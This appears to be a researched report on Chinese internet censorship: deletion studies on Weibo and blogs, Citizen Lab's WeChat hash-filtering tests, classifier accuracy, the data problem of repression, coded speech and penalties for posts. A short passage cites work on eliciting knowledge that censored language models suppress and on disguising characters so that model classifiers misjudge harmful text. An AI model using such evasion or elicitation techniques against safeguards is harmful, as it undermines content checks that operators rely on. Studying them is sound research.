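Whether a post criticised or supported the state made no measurable difference to whether censors removed it. They removed about 80% of both kinds of post about Ai Weiwei's arrest, protests in Inner Mongolia and bombings in Fuzhou over demolished housing, and about 10% of both kinds about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. Censors left up a blogger's post that accused the city government of Yulin of contempt for life and said its officials all had mistresses, but deleted another blogger's post that condemned the Fuzhou bomber and praised the government's compensation for lost homes.

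Censors deleted posts that did not call for any action, so the common summary "China allows criticism but censors calls to protest" oversimplifies the result. After the Fukushima nuclear accident, a rumour that iodised salt protected people from radiation set off panic buying in Zhejiang province, and censors removed posts about it that had nothing to do with the state. Censors also removed criticism of censorship itself at a high rate throughout the six months of the study. *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) gets the result backwards by listing criticism of the state as one of two main causes of censorship that the 2013 study identified.

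In a case from the data that closely resembles that of Lin's river, villagers in Jiangsu province gathered at a battery factory in January 2011 to demand answers about children with lead poisoning, and censors removed many of the posts about it. Judging by this case, censors would probably have left Lin's complaints about the smell online until neighbours gathered at the plant gates. After that, they might have removed even a post thanking the county for its quick response.

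King and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see posts that filters stopped before publication, or people who kept quiet because of threats. They expected threats and the resulting self-censorship to be the most important things they missed.

### The experiment of 2013

To see what filters stopped, King, Pan and Roberts had to submit their own posts. For *Reverse-engineering censorship in China* (2014), they opened two accounts on each of 100 sites, this time including Weibo, and submitted 1,200 posts between April and July 2013. Their assistants wrote about four events with collective action potential, such as a village protest over farmland taken for a golf course, and about policies and scandals without that potential. The researchers randomly assigned each account to submit either a supportive post about a protest and a critical one about a policy, or the reverse. The same people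 wrote all the versions using the same keywords, so writing style could not explain the results.

Writing about a protest or similar event raised the chance of censorship by 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government made no clear difference for 11 of the 12 events. Posts about an online photo campaign against child abuse and about Hong Kong's annual 1 July march were censored no more than posts about ordinary news, which suggests that the censors cared most about physical crowds in mainland China.

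The experiment also revealed censorship before publication, which the earlier study could not detect. Software on 66 of the 100 sites held at least some posts for review. It held 40% of all the team's posts, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of the posts were blocked before the public could read them.

This software was little better than chance at picking out posts about protests, and it held for review slightly more posts that supported the government than opposed it. A post praising an anti-corruption drive, for instance, could be held because it contained the word "corruption". Human censors later decided which posts to allow. These findings date from 2013, before companies had the classifiers that Tencent and Baidu now sell.

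Sites differed a great deal, with government-run ones holding the most posts for review and private ones the fewest. King and colleagues suggest this is because an official can lose a job over one missed post, while a private company needs lively discussion to attract users. The team also set up its own forum, closed to the public, and asked the software supplier how to keep it legal. The support staff recommended two or three censors for every 50,000 users, from which the researchers estimated that Chinese internet companies employed 50,000 to 75,000 censors.

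### Whether criticism is really tolerated

Critics of this finding argue that it leaves out criticism of top leaders, that platforms differ from one another, that who is writing matters more than the words, and that controls have tightened under Xi, who became Party leader in November 2012.

King and colleagues also tested whether censors were more likely to remove posts that criticised a leader. On 28 December 2013, Xi queued for steamed buns in an ordinary Beijing restaurant, and people used the news to discuss topics ranging from house prices to the lack of elections. The researchers collected 82,280 posts about the visit. Censors removed 18% of those that criticised Xi, 14% of those that supported him and 21% of those that only described what happened. The difference between critics and supporters could be due to chance. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because the researchers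 could only observe what happened, and they studied a single, good-humoured event.

Tone played a larger role in later data from Weibo. Arefi, Tschantz and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Post Deletion in Sina Weibo*, used records from a project that checked the timelines of about 120,000 users every 20 minutes from 2015 to 2018. They compared 64,022 censored posts with the same number of uncensored posts, sorted both into 14 topics by their text and images, and estimated what raised the risk of deletion. A negative tone was the only feature that raised the risk in every topic.

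The effect of tone varied widely by topic. Software scored each post from 0 (very negative) to 4 (very positive). On the usual reading of this type of model, each additional point cut the risk of deletion by about 37% for posts about the national legislature, 9% for posts about Xi and 6% for posts about protests. The small effect for protests fits the 2013 study, in which tone hardly mattered once people had taken to the streets, but the effect for the legislature does not. Still, a post can sound negative without criticising the state, as when someone grieves for the victims of a fire and blames nobody.

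The same study's "censorship rates" of 71% for protests and 43% for rainstorms are far above the real rates because the researchers chose a sample in which half of all posts were censored. Adjusting for the more than 40 million surviving posts the project recorded gives real rates of roughly 0.4% for protests and 0.1% for rainstorms. Posts mentioning Winnie the Pooh, a mocking nickname for Xi, disappeared about as often as the average post, perhaps because many were simply about the cartoon bear.

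Commercial pressure may explain why tone matters on Weibo. Arefi and colleagues cite leaked company logs showing that the government ordered Weibo to remove every post about an incident, but Weibo told its censors to deal only with the negative ones. They also cite research suggesting that platforms sometimes ignore orders for fear of being stricter than their competitors. If so, the posts that disappear reflect a compromise between what officials want and what a company thinks its users will tolerate, and that compromise can differ between platforms.

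*Who Not What*, the study of those logs, argues that censors watch particular people. The 2013 experiment could not test this, because it used new accounts with no history. It is good evidence of what happened to a stranger's post, but the same post might have been deleted if a well-known critic had written it. *A Classification System Approach in Predicting Chinese Censorship* (Ze, Hu and Prodani, 2025) cites earlier research suggesting that Weibo may automatically delete new posts from users who have repeatedly broken the rules. Tencent and Baidu advertise similar records of past violations. Lin, with 200 followers and two complaints, would have less to fear than a lawyer with a million followers, even if both wrote the same sentence.

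The 2013 experiment remains the best evidence on cause and effect, and it indicates that criticism alone rarely led to deletion at the time. Between 2015 and 2018, negative posts on Weibo were at greater risk of deletion. Tighter censorship under Xi may explain this, but the earlier researchers studied mostly blogs and defined criticism differently, so Weibo may have worked this way all along. Repeating the experiment on today's platforms, with both new and established accounts, would help settle the question.

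### Test messages on WeChat

Researchers cannot download other people's private messages, so Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, tests WeChat by sending messages between accounts it controls and checking whether they arrive. In 2016, it used accounts registered in China, Canada and the United States. WeChat no longer told users when it blocked a message, Digital Trends reported, and it filtered group chats more heavily than private ones. The tests covered more than 26,000 keywords that other Chinese services had blocked, according to a longer version of the Digital Trends article.

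The filter applied to accounts registered with a mainland Chinese phone number, even if the user later switched to a foreign one. It sometimes blocked messages only when they combined certain words, so a message with just one of them might pass. Silent blocking of this kind hinders communication without frightening people, since a sender who gets no reply may simply think the friend is busy.

In 2017, Citizen Lab found that WeChat filtered pictures as well as text. The app blocked the cover of a report on China's crackdown on human rights lawyers, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's WeChat censoring 'sensitive' photos, not just text, study shows*. Fortune (2017) reported that it also deleted images from the feeds where users share news with friends.

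Analysing every picture takes time, so WeChat first computes each file's MD5 hash, a string of 32 characters, and checks it against a list of hashes of sensitive files. The same file always has the same hash, and two different files almost never share one by accident. WeChat blocks a file at once if its hash is on the list, but a file with a new hash may get through while the software examines it. Citizen Lab's *WeChat Surveillance Explained* (2020) describes how the software reads any text in the file and compares images with a blacklist. If it finds something sensitive, it adds the hash to the list, and nobody with a Chinese account can then receive that file.

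The weakness of this method is that any change to a file, even an invisible one, produces a new hash. The researchers added random data to a cartoon of Liu Xiaobo, the late Nobel peace laureate, to make as many copies as they liked that looked identical but were new to WeChat.

Knockel, Parsons and colleagues (2020), in *We Chat, They Watch*, used such copies to test whether WeChat also examines files sent between people abroad. These files always arrive, so the researchers had to test this indirectly. They first sent a new, sensitive file between accounts registered in Canada, then sent the same file to a group that included a Chinese account. If WeChat blocked the file immediately, it must have examined it during the first conversation.

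Researchers sent at least 100 sensitive documents directly to Chinese WeChat accounts, and WeChat blocked none of them in real time. When they first passed three documents between Canadian accounts, all three then failed to reach the Chinese account. Pictures were harder to test because WeChat had begun to recognise some new ones instantly. It blocked 49 of 60 pictures sent directly and all 60 that had first passed between Canadian accounts. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

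A second test, which did not rely on statistics, used a flaw in MD5 that makes it possible to build two different pictures with the same hash. The researchers sent a sensitive picture between foreign accounts, then sent only the harmless picture with the same hash to the Chinese account. WeChat blocked all 20 harmless pictures, but it blocked none when the researchers had not sent the sensitive ones first. The harmless pictures contained nothing to censor, so only the shared hash can explain the result.

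Suppose Lin's cousin in Toronto uses WeChat to send a friend in Vancouver the photo of dead fish with a slogan across it. The friend receives it, and neither notices anything. If the software flags the slogan as sensitive, Lin's Chinese account can no longer receive that file from anyone, even if the cousin recalls the message. In ten tests, five of them with an account registered in Belgium, Knockel and colleagues recalled a document immediately, and WeChat still blocked it for the Chinese account an hour later.

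In this case, unusually, outsiders found a platform examining files that it did not block. They could not tell whether WeChat stored the sender's name with the file's hash, which a nervous user would most want to know. Tencent replied that it follows the law in every country where it operates, according to the Inquirer's *WeChat content outside China used for censorship*. The tests ran from November 2019 to January 2020, and WeChat may treat files differently now. Citizen Lab has also studied RedNote, another Chinese app, but the summary on the lab's website describes an analysis of network security, not filtering.

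### Training software to predict deletions

If censors follow consistent rules, software should be able to learn some of them from examples. Ng, Feldman and Peng (2020), in *Linguistic Fingerprints of Internet Censorship*, searched Weibo every five to ten minutes from August to December 2018 for 17 sensitive terms on subjects such as democracy, Donald Trump and a kindergarten abuse scandal. They collected about 41,000 posts and checked two days and two weeks later whether each was still there. Weibo's data service gave one error message when the platform had removed a post and another when the user had. By this measure, Weibo had censored 952 posts, or 2.3%.

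The team trained a classifier on those posts and an equal number that had not been censored. It classified about 80% correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Censored posts tended to be more negative and to contain more verbs and idioms. Uncensored posts were more positive and more often mentioned money or leisure. All the posts contained sensitive terms, so a list of those terms could not explain why only some were censored.

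The researchers also asked 37 people to guess which of 800 posts Weibo had censored. The participants spotted only 24% of the censored posts, and the paper uses this figure as its human baseline. They also correctly identified 84% of the uncensored posts, so they were right about 54% of the time overall. The software still did much better, though by less than the paper implies.

People in China may find it just as hard to tell what is safe. Weibo removed a post by someone who described hearing two Taiwanese women chat freely about an election in a metro station and feeling a breath of democracy. Another post, which quoted an American statement that Taiwan's democracy showed all Chinese people a better path, stayed up. Users who see this happen may avoid the whole subject, though the study did not test this.

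Ng and colleagues found only thin evidence that censors target collective action, though they believe their results support the idea. Their readers thought that 6% of the censored posts might lead to a protest or riot, compared with 4% of the posts that survived, and the readers rarely agreed on which ones. Judging posts one by one is also a poor test of the 2013 study, which was about posts on certain events, whatever each post said. The posts about the kindergarten scandal may be more revealing. In the sample, 48 of them were censored and five survived. Adjusted for how the team chose the surviving posts, these counts suggest that Weibo removed roughly one in five posts about the scandal, although an estimate based on five surviving posts could be far off.

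Ze and colleagues trained a modern language model on old data, Weibo posts from 2012. Given a censored post and a surviving one, the model scored the censored post higher about 94% of the time. A much simpler model, which looked only at the most suspicious word in each post, did so 77% of the time. The words that appeared only in censored posts included the name of Guo Wengui, a businessman who fell out with the Party, but also "moron" and "reputation". The last two were probably just rare words that happened to appear in a few deleted posts. A classifier can therefore predict deletions well and still give a misleading picture of the censorship rules.

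### Software or a human censor

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a person or software removed a post, and their main clue is how quickly it disappeared. In 2012, researchers following about 3,500 Weibo users whose posts were often deleted found that nearly 30% of deletions came within 5 to 30 minutes of posting and nearly 90% within a day. Ng and colleagues suggest that software made the quick deletions and people made the slow ones. That is a reasonable guess, but a reviewer can act within minutes, and software can delete old posts after someone adds a new word to its blocklist.

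Even counting deletions is difficult. Arefi and colleagues counted a post as censored only if Weibo returned the message "permission denied". They missed posts that Weibo had erased completely, because it returned the same message for those as for posts that users had deleted themselves. Their records imply that Weibo censored about 0.2% of posts, compared with 2.3% in the 2018 study and 13% in the 2011 one. The three teams used different platforms, subjects and definitions, so the falling figures do not mean that censorship declined. None of the teams could detect posts that a platform left online but showed to almost nobody.

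Platforms also make testing harder by limiting outside access. Weibo restricts how much data outsiders can collect, and WeChat has suspended accounts that researchers used for testing. *A Survey of Internet Censorship and its Measurement* (2025) describes testing every service as a massive effort because new platforms keep appearing and users move between them. These obstacles are partly why so much of the evidence predates the language models that companies and officials now use.

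More recent evidence tends to come from archives. China Digital Times' *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) lists 39 articles that its editors found deleted in November 2026, bringing the archive to 2,785. Their main subjects included a prison sentence for someone who had demanded unpaid wages and the suicide of an associate professor at Yan'an University. Both subjects could anger many readers, but neither is plainly a protest. The archive is good evidence that these articles disappeared, but we can't use it to estimate how many similar articles are still online, because the editors choose what to check.

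## How accurate automated monitoring is

Developers tend to report a filter's accuracy as one number. In 2021, a team from Shenyang Ligong University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences said its text censor was right more than 91% of the time, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese researchers say they've developed an AI text censor*. The newspaper put keyword filters below 70% and trained AI at about 80%. Such numbers mean little without knowing how much of the test material the program was supposed to flag. If Weibo censors about 0.2% of posts, as one of the outside tests implied, a program that flags nothing would be right about 99.8% of the time.

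In *AI-tocracy*, Cao, Li and Yue (2025) tested an automated censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company. Using several real-world datasets, they found that its decisions differed notably from those of human-led censorship. They concluded that its main strength is profiling users and categorising information on a large scale, which supports other methods of control. Human censors also disagree with one another, so some of the difference may not be software error.

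Better software may narrow this gap, but some political scientists argue that the gap can never close, either because repression spoils the data the software learns from or because the people a government most wants to find are rare.

### How repression spoils the data

The authoritarian data problem begins with self-censorship, according to Eddie Yang, a political scientist at Purdue University. People who fear punishment write less or choose safer words, so a classifier has few examples of dissent to learn from.

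In an invented example, 100 people in Lin's county blame officials for the state of the river in a year when enforcement is relaxed. Some mention bribes, some name the mayor, and some joke about the fish. After a few arrests, only ten people still complain, and all of them write that "the relevant departments" should pay attention. A classifier trained on those ten posts learns to spot that phrase. Then the chemical plant explodes, 500 people write what they really think, and most of their posts are unlike anything in the training data.

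Yang used about 10 million Weibo posts to compare how accurately AI censors posts under lighter and heavier repression, according to the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*. To approximate the methods of real censors, Yang used a model that an unnamed Chinese social media company had built to score posts for political sensitivity. Accuracy fell as repression increased.

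The newest version of the study, Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports the same result and finds that the problem is worst during political crises. It is due to appear in the *American Journal of Political Science*, according to Purdue University. The 2023 abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023), explains that this is because people reveal their true preferences in a crisis. In quiet times, people censor themselves and write few posts that the classifier would miss, which hides its weakness.

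In Yang's simulations, adding more posts from Chinese platforms improved accuracy only negligibly, because cautious users mostly repeat the same safe phrases. Accuracy improved significantly when Yang added posts by Chinese-language users of Twitter, who discussed similar subjects more frankly. Data from open societies therefore helps to train censorship systems in closed ones, a point that Yang and Roberts (2023) also make in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*.

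Foreign data also has limits. Farrell notes that Chinese speakers abroad do not talk as people in China would if nobody censored them. Law adds that the coded language of Weibo and WeChat may look nothing like posts on Western platforms, and cites simulations in which added data did not make up for the politically biased data. Yang's result is compatible with this, because a filter can improve a lot and still do worse than one trained on frank posts from inside China. Law advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write plainly, so that censors cannot collect their coded language.

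It is less certain how much the data problem matters in practice. A platform can keep copies of the posts it deletes and train on them, so deletion alone need not reduce its training data, but it can't recover posts that people never wrote. The test also depends on one company's model. If that model has the blind spots Yang describes, scores based on it would tend to understate them.

A censor in a crisis may not need fine judgement either. In 2011, censors removed most posts about certain protests whichever side the writers took, so they only had to recognise the subject. After the explosion, a platform could hide everything that mentions the plant, including praise for the fire brigade. This would silence the anger but also conceal what people think. Governments have other ways to find out, such as the petition systems Farrell mentions and opinion polls that only officials may read.

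The 2022 protests are the closest real case to Yang's prediction. *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO, describes how a movement against lockdowns grew over months despite extensive online censorship and surveillance, and ended in direct criticism of the central leadership. The protests show that censorship can fail in a crisis, but people who are angry enough will also organise by word of mouth, so we can't tell how much classifier errors contributed.

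### Finding ten people in a million

Systems that look for dangerous people use thresholds, as filters for posts do. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but also more innocent people, and raising it does the opposite. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. They argue that better technology cannot remove it and that it is most severe when the targets are rare.

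Their example is a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is right 99% of the time for both groups, it produces:

- **Correct alarms:** 99% of 10, or about 10 people.
- **False alarms:** 1% of 999,990, or about 10,000 people.

Only about one in a thousand people flagged is a real threat. At two hours per case, checking everyone on the list would take ten officers a year of full-time work. Raising the threshold might cut the false alarms to 1,000, but the system might then detect only six of the ten real threats.

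Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic, but that is true only if the error rate stays the same. A system that flagged only one in 100,000 innocent people would produce about ten false alarms, the same as the number of real targets. Adding a second, equally accurate check would cut 10,000 false alarms to 100 and keep nearly all ten targets on the list, provided its mistakes were unrelated to the first's. In practice, the mistakes probably overlap, because someone like a lawyer who often meets petitioners could look suspicious in both chat and travel records.

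Police can also avoid the problem by searching a smaller group. Say they keep a watchlist of 1,000 people, 100 of whom plan to join a protest. The same test would find 99 of them and wrongly flag nine others. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect, and that it can filter content with predictable cues. Their argument applies to searching a whole population for unknown dissidents, where it is convincing.

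### Why filtering posts is easier

Banned posts are much more common than dangerous people. The table shows the same 99% test applied to a million items in each case. Its rates for banned posts come from three earlier studies that measured the share of posts censors removed, which is a rough guide to the share they wanted to remove.

| What the software looks for | Targets per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
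|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare individuals | 10 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| Posts, at the rate implied by Weibo records from 2015–18 | 2,000 | 1,980 | 9,980 | 17% |
| Posts with sensitive terms, Weibo, 2018 | 23,000 | 22,770 | 9,770 | 70% |
| Posts on selected topics, many sites, 2011 | 130,000 | 128,700 | 8,700 | 94% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, but the share of alarms that are correct rises from almost none to nearly all. Filtering is therefore easiest within subjects that censors already consider sensitive. If this very accurate filter were applied to all of Weibo, about five out of six posts it flagged would be false alarms.

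Real filters may be much less accurate. The classifier that Ng and colleagues trained on Weibo posts with sensitive terms was right about 80% of the time. At that accuracy, software screening a million such posts would correctly remove 18,400 and wrongly remove 195,400. A company can reduce wrongful removals by raising the threshold for removal or having staff check doubtful cases.

Wrongly deleting a post also causes the censor much less trouble than wrongly accusing a person, because nobody has to visit the writer, who may never notice the deletion. Deleting harmless posts may even help the state. In *Normalization of Censorship*, Tony Zirui Yang (2025) combined evidence about censored content with experiments and found that when censors also remove everyday, non-political material, people come to see censorship as normal and less severe, and are less likely to resist it.

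Anastasopoulos and Lian expect false positives to cause a backlash, but their main example concerns freedom of movement rather than speech. During the pandemic, each person's phone showed a green, yellow or red health code, and people with a red code could be confined to their homes. Those who received one by mistake had no workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them from travelling to a protest. Anger at the lockdowns led to protests across the country that November, and in December the government dropped many restrictions. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this pattern of tightening and sudden loosening "threshold whiplash".

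The health code angered people, but the Henan officials are accused of abusing it on purpose, which is different from a classification error, and economic strain also pushed the government to change course. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a badly chosen threshold forced the change, and even weaker evidence of how people react when software deletes a harmless post.

### Whether language models solve the data problem

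Large language models learn from vast amounts of text, including foreign text, and can follow written instructions, so a censor who describes what to look for may not need thousands of labelled examples of dissent. The prompt in the dataset on the open server worked this way. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at the University of California, Berkeley, told reporters that a model trained on such instructions would make information control much more efficient and fine-grained, according to Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025). This is a forecast, and nobody has measured the accuracy of the system behind the dataset.

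Chinese models also appear to know a good deal about the subjects they avoid. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* used several techniques to draw out knowledge that these models normally suppress, and the techniques worked well even on very capable models. It also found that the models' untruthful answers were easy to detect, in one method by asking the same model to classify them. A censor only needs a model to recognise a post about a massacre, and a model that refuses to discuss the massacre may still be able to do that.

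However, the text that models learn from is not neutral. Yang and Roberts (2021), in *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, trained language software on Baidu Baike, a Chinese online encyclopedia, and on the Chinese edition of Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two versions of the software associated very different adjectives with democracy, freedom and collective action. Baidu Baike was much larger, with more than 27 million entries compared with 1.3 million in the Chinese Wikipedia (Yang 2024, *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*). Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, found that state-controlled media can shape what models write by influencing training data.

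A biased model can still work well for censorship, because one that has learned the official view of an event may be good at detecting posts that depart from it. *Automating Autocracy*, Yang's dissertation based on experiments with commercial systems and open language models, concludes that authoritarian politics both makes AI more useful for repression and limits that usefulness.

A model's built-in refusals could do more harm to accuracy. In *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?* (2026), an interview with the political scientist Rory Truex, Margaret Roberts said that when she used DeepSeek to analyse Chinese legal documents, it declined some questions and got others wrong. Jennifer Pan of Stanford University, who worked with Roberts on the studies of 2011 and 2013, was asking DeepSeek about visits to the Great Wall when Mao Zedong came up and the whole chat vanished. Roberts suggests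 that a model like this might also be bad at deciding which posts are sensitive. Pan says that such deletions happen in the application around the model, so a company that runs the model on its own servers could probably avoid them.

This evidence suggests that language models weaken Yang's result for dissent expressed in plain words about familiar subjects. They help less with new events and new ways of speaking, which are common in a crisis.

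### Coded speech

People in China often disguise what they write by replacing a character with one that sounds the same or looks similar, or by mixing in emojis and foreign letters. In Mandarin, "poison" and "read" are both pronounced *dú*, so Lin could complain that the plant has "read" the river. A list of banned words would not catch the sentence, but neighbours would understand it at once.

People also use coded language well beyond politics. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) examines Chinese online reviews in which customers use it to criticise businesses without being detected. In the title, "newspaper eat", *bào chī*, sounds like a hurried *bù hǎo chī*, "not tasty". The study cites earlier tests in which language models had difficulty with such substitutions and often relied on memorised patterns. A model may therefore recognise a popular code but miss a new one.

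*SinoGlyphBench* (2026) compares how well language models judge harmful Chinese texts and copies of them disguised with altered characters. Disguising the whole text reduced their accuracy the most, and disguising only the words that carried the harmful meaning reduced it more than disguising only the rest. The models sometimes misread the characters, sometimes read them but missed the message, and sometimes understood the message but made the wrong final decision.

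Software can also decode some disguised words. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with a list of offensive words and a map of characters that sound alike. It marks every place where a listed word might be hidden, then uses a language model to check which reading fits the rest of the sentence. The program outperformed other methods on two Chinese datasets and needed no special training. If "poison" were on the list, it might well recover what Lin meant, because the next sentence mentions dead fish.

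The method still has to be given the words to look for. It would not help if people in the county began to write "the fish are sleeping well", because each word in that sentence has its normal meaning. It also would not help with the blank sheets of paper that protesters held up in 2022, which had no words on them. These studies also mostly test insults and other abusive language, so they are only an indirect guide to political speech, where codes may change faster because the risks are greater.

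People who don't know the code won't understand a coded complaint, and a researcher who searches for "poison" won't find it. If half the people complaining in a town write "read" instead, the researcher's count of complaints falls by half even though no one has stopped complaining.

### Why companies still hire reviewers

*Lost in Pronunciation* (2025), a study of offensive words disguised by sound, reports that language models are good at detecting explicit violations but that people still have to judge implied meanings. Law gives the same reason why China still uses human censors. For example, a local reviewer may know the implied meaning behind a sudden wave of posts about sleeping fish.

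But human reviewers are slow. Suppose a platform receives 10 million posts a day and its software can't confidently classify 1% of them. If one person can check 1,000 posts in a shift, the platform needs 100 reviewers. When a disaster happens, that share may rise to 5%, and the platform would need 500 reviewers within hours. If it can't find them, it must leave the doubtful posts up, hold them all back, or rely on the software's uncertain classifications. Law sees such moments as an opportunity for protest slogans to spread.

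Language models could shorten the queue, but Pan told Truex that nobody knows whether governments will benefit overall, because the models that help to sort information also produce far more of it. Roberts expects a back-and-forth in which the state finds a use for AI, citizens adapt, and the state responds. Roberts also said that automation may free the government from relying on staff who have their own interests. Anastasopoulos and Lian are less sure that it will, because local officials can still hide alerts to look competent or inflate them to look vigilant, and vendors can overstate their products' reliability.

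### The panopticon bluff

A monitoring system that makes many mistakes can still silence people who believe it makes none. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this the panopticon bluff, after the philosopher Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century prison design. A single guard could look into any cell at any time, so prisoners had to behave as if they were always being watched. They argue that governments and technology firms that describe AI as all-knowing can make people censor themselves far beyond what the state can monitor.

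They also expect the bluff to fail once people see the system make mistakes. They cite research on "algorithm aversion", which found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it err. But those people were deciding whether to use an algorithm's judgement, while a Weibo user is deciding whether to risk being punished by an algorithm. Errors could make that user more cautious by making it harder to tell what is safe to say.

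The bluff also works only on people who think about surveillance. Experiments are needed to measure how much beliefs about surveillance change what people write. If they do change it, the bluff makes the data problem worse.

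## Punishments for online speech and what users say about them

Whether Lin writes about the river depends partly on what Lin expects to happen afterwards. Usually nothing happens, but when something does, the platform is more likely to act than the police. Penalties range from a hidden post to years in prison.

### The range of penalties

The table lists penalties from mildest to most severe. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2022) lists most of them as penalties that Weibo users face. The row on family, school and employer draws on cases from 2026.

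| Penalty | Who usually imposes it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking, hiding or deleting a post | The platform | A gap, if somebody saved a copy |
| Muting an account for days, weeks or months | The platform | Little, unless the user mentions it |
| Closing an account for good | The platform | An empty or missing profile |
| Pressure through family, school or employer | Local officials or the institution | Nothing, unless somebody talks |
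| A police summons | The police | Usually nothing |
| Administrative detention, for up to 15 days | The police, without a trial | A notice, if the police publish one |
| Criminal detention, trial and prison | Police, prosecutors and courts | Some judgments and press reports |

A user can lose an account without getting a milder penalty first. In autumn 2026, people reported permanent bans from WeChat and from QQ, Tencent's other messaging service, after they posted "Lately, I've grown used to quiet, uneventful days". The Chinese sentence contains the three characters of Xi Jinping's name, scattered among others, and Human Rights in China relays the explanation that this likely triggered a keyword scan. Famous users can be punished too. In October 2026, the Weibo account of Tsai Kangyong, a Taiwanese television host, lost all its posts and all 36 million followers just after Tsai attended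 the opening of a mayoral candidate's campaign headquarters in Taipei.

Some users face pressure outside the platform. In November 2026, a feminist blogger on WeChat wrote that the Women's Federation, a Party-led organisation, had pressured her through her father. The post stayed online, according to China Digital Times' *Women's Federation Pressures Feminist Blogger Through Father* (2026), so a count of deleted posts would miss this case.

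Universities punish people too. Harbin Engineering University gave 20 students disciplinary warnings for using VPNs to reach foreign websites and do research, allegedly after another student informed on them. China Digital Times' *Meeting the Challenge of the Internet by Banning All Online Criticism* (2026) reports that since September 2026, many universities and government departments have warned that using a VPN may count against a person in civil-service exams, postgraduate admissions and political background checks. Students who think the police are very unlikely to visit them may still worry about getting a place on a master's course.

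### Four police cases

In April 2025, a user surnamed Zhang bypassed the Great Firewall to reach a foreign website and filled in a form about working hours at a former employer. Zhang wrote that staff finished at 10:30 every night and normally worked Saturdays, though with overtime pay. Less than 12 hours later, police detained Zhang on suspicion of "picking quarrels and provoking trouble" and took Zhang's phone and computer, according to Radio Free Asia's *境外网站写加班经历 中国网民被控寻衅滋事* (2026).

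When police base this charge on false information, rules from 2013 require that the writer made up or spread the falsehood, stirred up trouble and caused serious public disorder. Zhang's lawyer argued that the details were true and had not spread. The police later released Zhang on bail, which does not end a case in China. Most of this account comes from the defence, and it does not explain how the police found the entry so quickly.

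In June 2026, police in Kunming detained a woman surnamed Li for ten days over Weibo posts that insulted Zhang Guimei, a well-known headteacher. They also accused Li of stirring up hostility between regions and between men and women. People had read the posts 1,989 times. Lin, who has 200 followers, would reach that number with about ten posts if every follower read each one. A lead from the cyber police started the case, according to the *Beijing News*' *公然侮辱张桂梅、恶意挑起地域歧视 一女子被云南警方行拘* (2026), but it is unclear whether software or a person first noticed the posts.

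In September 2025, Gao Guanghua, who lives in a rural county in Yunnan, commented on WeChat about the removal of the local education chief. Police detained him for four days for defamation, then admitted that they had broken procedure, cancelled the penalty, paid compensation and apologised in person. They also promised to investigate the officers responsible. When Gao asked them to publish the result, they called it internal information and offered to explain it only in person. In 2026 a court sided with the police, according to 中华网's *男子因评论被错误拘留案后续 追责透明度引争议* (2026).

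In the last case, an 18-year-old influencer surnamed Wu, who had more than 800,000 followers, posted videos mocking a ten-year-old boy after the boy died of leukaemia in January 2026. The boy's father complained to the police and also sued. 中华网's *18岁网红网暴10岁患癌男童被行拘 冷血言论引发公愤* (2026) reports that officers travelled to another region to find Wu and detained him for seven days. Wu still had 11,000 followers on the app RedNote when the article appeared, so a police penalty does not always lead to an account ban.

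Software probably caught the sentence about uneventful days. A father reported Wu, and a fellow student allegedly informed on the group in Harbin. In these few cases, software led to account bans, while the police or university cases with a known origin began with a person or a police unit. Cases that reach the press are not a random sample, so this pattern may not hold more widely. The pattern still matters for the panopticon bluff, because people who fear informers have no reason to relax when they learn that the software makes mistakes.

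### How many people are punished

There is no reliable total of people punished for what they wrote online. According to Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom around the world, the regulator reported that 127,878 social media accounts were closed in 2023. That is less than 1% of the yearly average implied by the 170 million accounts in the article that Cowhig posted, so the two figures must measure different things. Perhaps the smaller one covers only closures that the regulator ordered. Neither figure shows how many people were punished or separates out political speech.

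Court records show only some of these punishments. Cases like those of Li, Gao and Wu reach a judge only if somebody challenges the penalty or brings a separate lawsuit. A summons or a talk with a user's father usually leaves no public record. Freedom House reports that the Supreme People's Court website has blocked visitors from outside China since September 2023, which makes it harder for foreign researchers to use even the judgments that exist.

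The charge can also hide a link to speech, or suggest one that doesn't exist. In October 2026, police travelled a long way to Xinjiang and detained Zhang Wenbin, a volunteer who lives and works there and has investigated industrial pollution for years, according to China Digital Times' *Translations on Environmental Activist's Detention* (2026). China Digital Times' *刑事拘留37天后，环保志愿者张文斌被逮捕* (2026) reports that police arrested Zhang on suspicion of extortion on the 37th day, normally the last on which they can hold a suspect without formal arrest. The charge may be sound, or it may be meant to punish Zhang's campaigning while making Zhang look like an ordinary criminal. Either way, a researcher counting speech offences would leave the case out.

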